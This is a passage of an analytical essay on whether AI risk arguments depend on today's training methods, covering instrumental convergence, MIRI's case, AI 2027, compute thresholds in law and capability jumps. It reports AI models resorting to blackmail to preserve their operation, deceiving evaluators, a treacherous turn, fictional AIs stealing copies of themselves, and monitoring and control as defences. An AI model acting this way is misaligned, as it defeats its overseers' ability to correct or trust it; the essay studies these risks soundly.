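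The team has also prepared for one specific change from current systems, the loss of readable reasoning. Shah and Farquhar want to keep models' visible reasoning readable for as long as possible. If they lose it, they expect they will probably rely next on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what a model does on the assumption that it may be hostile. They have started to build such monitoring into agents that Google uses internally. They have also developed a measure of how much hidden reasoning a new architecture can do, and applied these ideas to a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time.

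## The view that the main danger does not depend on the training method

Shah and colleagues would have to rethink their plan if a new paradigm took over, but some earlier writers on AI risk think the danger itself would hardly change. They started from what it takes to pursue a goal well and drew conclusions about any machine that does so, rather than extending trends from existing systems. If they are right, the objection to surprise-free extrapolation does not apply to the central threat models, though it may still apply to the dates and remedies people attach to them.

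### From almost any goal to power

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that he expected in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". When he presented the argument at a conference in March 2008, he said he didn't care whether engineers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so long as the system took the actions most likely to achieve some goal (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009).

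Omohundro's example was a robot that only wants to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it can't play chess, so it has a reason to prevent that. Extra computers would help it play, and nothing in its goal makes it care whose they are. If somebody gave it a different goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any such system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

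He also expected self-improving systems to develop consistent preferences. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without becoming better off. A system that could rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up with an explicit utility function, a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome.

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper, holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He allowed for exceptions, though. An agent that never meets anyone able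 to exploit its inconsistencies gains little by removing them, and one without cheap technology may find that extra resources are not worth acquiring. The orthogonality thesis also covers only which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build.

"Any design" was probably too strong. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objected that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so it can't choose to disable its off switch, however much computation it gets. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot acts in the world and predicts what will happen. His argument therefore covers systems that represent themselves and their surroundings well enough to include an off switch in their plans. Agents that browse the internet and run code are much closer to this than a chess program is, whatever method produced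 them.

It is less clear how strongly agents with different goals would converge on the same means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and tried to make them mathematical. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study what agents with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow found some bias towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but thought this gave only weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

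Current models provide some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. In simulations by the AI company Anthropic, many leading language models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. This looks like one of Omohundro's drives. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue instead, in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, that the models learned from human writing that people with leverage and few alternatives often coerce others. If that is the whole explanation, a system that had never read human writing might not resort to blackmail. But people use blackmail because it sometimes works, and a good enough planner could discover that without reading about it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same scenario on an equally capable agent trained without human text, but no such agent exists yet.

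### Where the training method comes back in

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, combines this general reasoning with claims about today's methods. It published *The Problem* in August 2025, a month before Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The steps in MIRI's argument vary considerably in how much they depend on the training method.

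| Step in MIRI's argument | Dependence on the training method |
|---|---|
| AI can go far beyond the best people | Very little, though the method affects how soon |
| An AI that can complete long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently | Little, if such projects really require lasting goals |
| Most goals give it reasons to gain resources and resist correction | Little, once it can plan in the real world |
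| Its goals won't be the ones its developers wanted | Heavy, because methods differ in which goals they produce and how well people can inspect them |
| It will be able to defeat humanity | Indirect, through how fast it arrives and how well people have prepared |

MIRI argues that finishing a long project in a surprising world requires continually finding ways around obstacles. This persistence is all MIRI means by goal-oriented behaviour, which doesn't require the AI to have feelings. Stockfish, the top chess program, switches to another plan when an opponent blocks one. On this view, a person trying to shut down a much more capable system with goals in the real world would be another obstacle to it. MIRI saw an early sign of this persistence in OpenAI's o1, which planned for longer and acted more tenaciously than earlier language models.

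This argument has a gap, because persistence at a task is different from having one aim that outlasts every task. An accountant can work persistently on a tax return without resisting a move to another client. The argument's strength depends largely on whether an AI could run a project lasting years in the same way, or would need something closer to a permanent goal of its own.

Part of the step about wrong goals applies beyond gradient descent, because goal misgeneralisation can happen under any method that scores only behaviour, including evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but MIRI points out that people ended up with a craving for sweet and fatty food that served them well until they invented junk food. The same problem would arise for Byrnes's brain-like AGI.

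But a method can leave the wrong goal without being likely to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 goals fit the training equally well and only ten of them are safe. A method that picked among them at random would produce a safe goal 1% of the time. If imitating people made each safe goal 1,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance would be

10 × 1,000 / (10 × 1,000 + 990) ≈ 91%

Nobody knows the real numbers for any method, but the general argument can't supply them.

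MIRI largely accepts this and expects that better ways of building AI exist in principle. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's central prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The prediction would still apply to a new method that was just as opaque, but not to one that let developers choose a system's goals and check them.

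People who accept the general argument can still disagree widely about the risk. Joseph Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), divides the argument into premises and gives each a rough probability. He first estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Both think that power is useful for many goals, so most of the difference must come from other questions, such as how hard it is to build a system with the right goals.

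### What the older writers expected

These arguments have already been through one big change of method, the arrival of language models. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines a public that has grown used to driverless cars and military robots getting safer as they get smarter. One group of researchers then tests a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself, in a sealed environment. It behaves better and better, so they let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book, he expected a crossover point after which the AI would do most of the work of improving itself, and a fast or medium-paced rise from there.

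Instead, large companies released general-purpose chatbots to the public years before AI could match people at science in general. The models learned from human writing. Company staff trained each new one, with growing help from AI, rather than leaving the models to rewrite themselves in seclusion. A colleague of Yudkowsky's admitted that the two of them had not expected language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

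In 2012, Bostrom wrote that simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That makes sense if programmers write the goals themselves, but it has been a poor guide to how AI developed. Developers first trained language models to imitate people, whatever final goals the models may have, if any.

Real developers have also repeatedly caught models cheating and deceiving people, whereas the researchers in Bostrom's scenario see nothing wrong in the sandbox. MIRI replies that the first models to plot against their evaluators are bad at it, which leads some observers to dismiss this kind of behaviour too soon. That may be right, but it implies that developers can get some warning, at least for a while.

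Yudkowsky and Soares kept the lone self-improving system. In a story that takes up three chapters of their book, a company trains an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. Kraus finds the story's setting implausible because Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then OpenAI was already replaying tens of thousands of coding tasks to look for misbehaviour in its models. This counts against the story's setting more than against the argument, because tests can miss misbehaviour.

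The argument did not depend entirely on a forecast of seed AI. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* described its researchers as highly uncertain about how the field would develop, and they expected only, and correctly, that reasoning and planning would be important to very capable systems. But the argument fits almost any route to superintelligence, so the arrival of language models was unlikely to refute it, and the fact that it still applies is little evidence that it is right.

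### Whether a grasp of human values makes alignment easier

The sharpest dispute about the older arguments is over how well language models understand what people want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and worried that it wouldn't care about them. But he said that MIRI had also worried about the separate problem of specifying human values in a form that a machine could use.

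Barnett's main example is a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction left out everything else he cared about. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and can identify good outcomes about as well as an ordinary person can. He argued that developers could in principle use a model like this to judge outcomes for another AI, so at least the specification problem had turned out easier than MIRI suggested.

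Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get those values into the AI's preferences, which is harder when the values are complicated.

A participant tried to restate Barnett's answer as the claim that the target is now simple, because a short piece of code can tell the AI to ask GPT what is good. Somebody on MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than a superintelligence and doesn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and share all its knowledge. This is a good answer to the analogy, but developers would still have to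 make the system act on the advice.

Barnett seems right on the narrower point. Soares's talk did present misspecified instructions as a serious problem, and that problem has become easier. MIRI's emphasis has shifted accordingly. *The Problem* says that developers aren't on track for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose. MIRI had worried about both problems before, but the broom example no longer illustrates the main one well.

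Yudkowsky is also right that correct answers about ethics don't show what a system will do when it has power. But his critics asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agreed with MIRI, thought current models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is making much more powerful ones care robustly. He said he would change his mind if models could resist attempts to talk them out of their rules without extra filters on their inputs or outputs. This test is useful because developers can run it now, though passing it would not show how a superintelligence would behave.

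We should be somewhat suspicious of a conclusion that stays just as gloomy after one argument for it weakens, unless another argument has become stronger. One commenter offered a stronger argument, saying that the success of deep learning greatly reduced the chances of alignment because its networks are so opaque. The commenter also saw the central role of language models as a small point in favour, because readable sentences might become an essential part of how AI thinks. These two updates are coherent, but they rest entirely on facts about the training method, and the second has been weakening as visible reasoning becomes less informative.

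### What a general argument leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares say little about when superintelligence will arrive, beyond predicting that somebody will eventually build it. They can't derive a date from instrumental convergence, because it would be equally true whether the first dangerous system were two years away or 200.

This view also doesn't provide a clear list of warning signs. If an AI might behave well only because it is weak, its good behaviour is poor evidence of its goals, but that doesn't show how capable it must be before it would pretend, or how long it could keep pretending. MIRI argues that developers will have to succeed on the first critical try, because an AI that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems too powerful to stop. If progress is gradual, the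 last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one, so methods that worked on the safe system would be more likely to work on the dangerous one. Deliberate deception is the difficult case, because a small gain in ability could give a system its first real opportunity to act on goals it had all along.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) deliberately accepted a similar loss of detail. They introduced the term "prepotence" so that researchers could keep discussing existential risks as paradigms changed. An AI technology is prepotent, roughly, if humanity couldn't stop its effects on the world. The term is useful for deciding what counts as a danger, but an engineer choosing how to train next year's model would need to know much more.

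MIRI's own remedy depends on how developers train AI. It wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored places. That suits systems that need enormous data centres, but not the cheap training run that Byrnes expects. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. This ban would cover other methods in principle, but governments would find it much harder to check what a few people were doing with ordinary computers.

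## What published AI scenarios and rules take for granted

Byrnes claims that most alignment researchers assume today's training methods will last, but he bases this largely on his impression of the field. Published scenarios and laws are easier to check, because readers can see what the writers held fixed, what they varied, and what would stop working if developers trained AI differently. A few prominent documents can show how the assumption gets into a plan, though not how common it is.

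### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, summarizes the plot in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and an arms race follows.

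The authors relied partly on trend extrapolation, but training methods change in their story. In March 2027, OpenBrain makes two algorithmic breakthroughs. The first is "neuralese", in which a model passes its internal state forward from step to step and no longer has to put its thoughts into words. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

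of information. The authors reckon that the internal state can carry over 1,000 times as much. The second breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. The company spends a great deal of computation on getting good answers, for example by letting many copies of a model work on a problem for a long time. It then trains a model to reach the same answers quickly, and starts again from the improved model.

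Like Astra's loops, neuralese would fit Google DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, but it would make visible reasoning much less informative. OpenAI released Astra six months before the date in the story. Astra may be only a small step towards neuralese, but the story had described a kind of change that companies turned out to be interested in.

The scenario is still a baseline with very few variations. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending, scrapping and restarting it many times until they found it plausible. They then wrote a more hopeful branch "starting from roughly the same premises". The endings split in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor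 loyal to itself, and AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older model and trains replacements that have to reason in English, so that its staff can catch them lying. People survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

The endings of AI 2027 differ only in the committee's decision and its consequences, so we can't learn from comparing them what would happen if language models stalled or neuralese never worked. The slowdown ending also works only if OpenBrain can go back to a readable kind of model and still keep up, and AI 2027 doesn't vary that assumption. If the strongest system were Byrnes's brain-like AGI, there might be no readable version to go back to.

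MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. This resembles Shell's three-miracles scenario, except that in the slowdown ending people need the miracles to survive.

The dates have slipped. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was the most likely single year for the story's events, and their median forecasts were already somewhat later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) covered Kokotajlo's further rethinking in January 2026. The following month the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on track. At that pace, the 27 months from publication to human-level AI in mid-2027 would become

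27 / 0.65 ≈ 42 months

which ends around October 2028. This is a correction to speed. It leaves open whether the route was right, because a scenario can run late for years before anyone can tell that it has gone wrong in some other way.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a network learns in training. That includes their algorithms, so the plan needs a way other than secrecy to stop outsiders from using them.

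### Scenarios that vary the pace or the kind of harm

Official scenarios mostly vary how fast AI improves. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats three possibilities as plausible up to 2030: progress slows or levels off, continues at its present rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI helps with AI research. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* uses four similar scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

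These sets cover a much wider range of speeds than *AI 2027*, and all of them include futures without steady progress. But a scenario defined by pace may not show whether the method has changed. If a company replaced language models with systems whose reasoning people can't read, and progress barely paused, that would still count as the "continues" scenario.

The British Government Office for Science varied more in its five scenarios for 2030, written in 2023. They are built from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on. In one scenario, highly capable but unpredictable open models appear in the late 2020s, and in another, AI falls short of expectations. This comes closer to varying the technology itself, since safety and capability can change separately. The training method is not one of the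 five uncertainties, though a reader could treat safety as a stand-in for it.

Forecasters who work directly with computing trends can be more explicit. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov expects models to improve perhaps 1.5 times less from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028. By his estimate, the 2031 model gets 11 times as much pretraining computation as the 2028 one, but it needs 15 times as much training data as exists, up from 4 times. This is the kind of argument Wack wanted, with a named input and an estimate of the shortfall. Nesov adds that predictions about the current paradigm matter only while the paradigm does, and that algorithmic advances can come suddenly. He calls these "standard caveats", which slightly supports Byrnes's complaint, since people who add a caveat routinely may not do anything differently because of it.

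In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory. The essay sorts bad outcomes into catastrophic misuse, AI that escapes control, a few people seizing power, a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of smaller failures combined. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, the backlash slows the building of data centres, and computing power gets scarce. After a serious terrorist attack involving AI, the American government restricts new models to secret use, and China starts a secret project too. One side eventually thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

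Kahn and Wiener left war and economic depression out of their standard world, whereas Barak includes such events but keeps AI training unchanged. He prefers *AI 2027* to Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability, though he thinks even *AI 2027* is less likely than it once looked.

His main reason is that current models show what he calls bounded misalignment. A model may cheat at a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously cared about, but it doesn't secretly work toward an unrelated long-term goal. If that is right, a company can use one model to monitor another without much fear that they will collude, and the monitor can even be the stronger of the two. Adding more monitors would also catch more failures, which wouldn't happen if all the models were colluding.

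Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps build its successors, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 generations is 10% less misaligned than the last. The final one has

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

times the original misalignment. If each is 10% worse, it has 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as much. But if a new training method turns the 10% improvement into a 10% deterioration after ten generations, the result is

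0.9¹⁰ × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

and nearly all the progress is lost. Barak says openly that bounded misalignment may not last as capabilities grow. He trusts careful monitoring, including during training, to show whether it has ended. That is reasonable for a gradual change in systems much like today's, but less so for a new kind of system that the monitors can't interpret.

### Training compute in law

Legislators have often used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models their rules cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

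New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a computing cost above $100 million, and it covered some cheaper models that developers had trained on a frontier model's answers. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and adopted the $500 million revenue threshold.

The computing threshold works only if the relation between computation and ability is fairly stable. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how loose this relation has become. They appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his response to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that AI companies adopt common limits on their progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan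 disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

The disclosure surprised people who follow such numbers closely. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He argued that it would burden smaller developers, and he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic had given a hint in March 2025, when it told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, though later ones would be much bigger.

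This doesn't exempt Anthropic from California's law, SB 53. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov noted that Kaplan's statement covers most models, so the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Training one model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but not on a model below the threshold, even one that advanced the state of the art. backslashN adds that Anthropic's figure includes training after pretraining, so the company can't be below the threshold merely because it left that training out. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would avoid the law entirely, however capable they were.

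The gap will probably widen. Nesov guesses that Fable took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, the rate that Shah and colleagues cite for language performance, a model equally good would slip under the threshold after

8 × log₂ 3 ≈ 13 months.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would delay the problem by only another 8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months, and would cover many of the smaller developers Sacks was worried about. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms have improved much more slowly than this rate implies, but a slower rate would still only delay the problem.

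All of this happened within the existing paradigm, as developers kept pretraining large networks and then applying reinforcement learning. The rule stopped tracking ability because it depended on the computation needed for a given ability staying roughly constant, which is a more specific assumption than the paradigm continuing.

Pachocki's proposed measure, pretraining loss, has a related weakness because it records only how well a network predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The exact gaps are unreliable because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from differing test conditions. Still, a company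 under a limit on loss could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could introduce new alignment risks. He would combine measures of a finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

### Revenue, review and self-improvement

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) treats its threshold as provisional. One of its findings acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law only requires the state's technology department to recommend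 changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature would have to act on them.

The revenue threshold is less sensitive to training methods, because a company that earns billions from AI will meet it however it trains its models. But SB 53 requires a developer to meet the computing threshold as well, so the revenue test can only narrow coverage. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size separately, including computation, valuation, research spending and staff, and would let a commission adjust the 10²⁶ figure. None of these measures would cover the team of 15 that Byrnes imagines. Its training run would use 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of the computing threshold, and the team might have no revenue.

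Newer proposals are based on what AI does. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations California published in November 2026 include baseline standards for all AI companies, the power to order an emergency shutdown, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds such self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. These rules would apply as readily to a brain-like AGI as to a language model, but only if someone knew the AGI existed.

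*Plan A* also faces the difficulty of finding large computing clusters. As backslashN explains, the plan lets companies share algorithms openly because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computation than *Plan A* assumes, inspectors would have more clusters to find and watch. A commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and the slowdown couldn't last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the really dangerous abilities require, which Kaplan's figure doesn't settle.

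Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already proposed a different way to use computing records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they want each company to log everything its chips do and shift computation away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66% of the company's computation to 20%. They concede that the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown if companies were determined to cheat, but think better auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Because the limit covers a company's whole research effort, it would still constrain the company if individual training runs needed less computation, but it wouldn't constrain a group outside the scheme.

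### Who states the assumption

| Document | Baseline | What varies | Change of training method | What depends on today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's 2025 plan | Learning and search keep producing the best systems | Timing and speed | Discussed; the plan would need rethinking | Its oversight methods and its decision to postpone some risks |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | One committee's decision | Two breakthroughs, the same in both endings | The hopeful ending, which needs readable models |
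| *AI 2040: Plan A* | A verified deal between the US and China | Mainly policy | Companies share new algorithms | Dangerous training must need clusters big enough to monitor |
| International AI Safety Report; OECD | None preferred | Pace of progress | No scenario of its own | Little directly, since neither is a plan |
| British scenarios of 2023 | None preferred | Capability, control, safety, use, geopolitics | Not among the five uncertainties | Little directly |
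| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | More computation, with data running short | Size of model and amount of data | Set aside in a stated caveat | The whole forecast |
| Windows on Theory | None | Kind of disaster | None | AI monitors that don't collude |
| SB 53 | Capable models take over 10²⁶ operations | Duties, by revenue | None, but a yearly review | Which models and companies the law covers |

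The critics are right that none of these writers built a scenario around a different way of training AI and compared it with the others. But they would be wrong to claim that everyone leaves the assumption unstated. Shah and colleagues devote much of their plan to it, Nesov and Barak each concede that it could be wrong, and California's legislators wrote their doubts about it into the law. The official scenarios discuss it least, but they also don't commit anyone to a particular safety method.

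The more serious fault is stating a broad assumption and then building something that depends on a narrower one, as DeepMind and California's legislators both did. *AI 2027* differs in that it depicts the change that would hurt safety most, but its hopeful characters then undo it.

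## Whether AI capabilities jump

Google DeepMind's plan puts off addressing some risks because Shah and colleagues expect general capability to rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Byrnes expects a new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most. The history of technology gives some idea of how often such jumps happen, and AI's record up to December 2026 gives more direct evidence. To use either, we need a measure of how big a jump is.

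### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress arrived. Suppose the best machine of five years ago scored 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that scores 800 has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10–100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation.

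The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced all 14. Among the large jumps, the first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled roughly 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean, and nuclear weapons equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

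These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers started with technologies that they or other people thought might be discontinuous. They therefore treat their results as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of these, or 8% of all the technologies, would count as large and robust on closer inspection, and thought even this might be too high.

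Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a building's height (13 of 16), than in trends that came close to measuring how well a product did its job (two of six). A builder can set a height record by paying for a very tall tower. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. By analogy, a jump on one AI test is less surprising than a jump in general usefulness would be.

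Whether a change counts as a jump can depend on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. Compared with a linear or exponential trend, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped 11 times between 1637 and 1876. But it never jumped more than ten years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

The researchers found no jump in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. They also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a competition in 2012, though they had only two earlier years for comparison. Before finishing the study, AI Impacts had described the arguments that AGI would be an exception as "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

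This is only mildly reassuring, because ten years is a very long time in AI. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. The computation in the largest training runs also grew about fourfold a year until 2024. If both rates held, a normal year of progress would be worth 6 × 4 = 24 times as much computation, and ten years would be worth

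24¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹³

times as much. A new method worth a mere two years would be like multiplying computation by 576. A company that had prepared only for the next few increases in scale could be badly caught out, yet AI Impacts would not count the event even as a moderate discontinuity. Its study is therefore good evidence against leaps of a century, but it can't rule out the smaller ones that would upset a safety plan.

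The sixfold figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the gains arrive evenly. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which Byrnes relies on, suggest that a few changes such as the transformer account for much of the improvement.

### Scores that make smooth progress look sudden

For several years, the main argument about jumps in AI concerned emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, including certain kinds of arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

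Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps often came from how the models were scored. Most of the jumps appeared on measures that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the same models improved gradually.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task requires a 20-digit answer, the model's errors are independent, and each generation of models makes fewer errors per digit:

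| Generation | Errors per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate halves each generation, so there is no sudden change between the second and the fifth. But someone who looked only at the last column would see two useless models followed by rapid success.

One reply is that people often care about the last column. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number won't reach the right account, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a harmful plan works only when every part of it works, the harm arrives as suddenly as the last column suggests, even if the error rate fell smoothly.

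Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a forecaster can sometimes predict a sudden success by tracking a measure that gives partial credit. This helps only if somebody has found such a measure beforehand and knows how far it has to improve. That is easy for arithmetic, where one can count errors per digit, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the ability to run a company or deceive an auditor.

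### A test of research judgement

The choice of measure still matters in 2026. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments, an ability that could speed up AI research. They wrote eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

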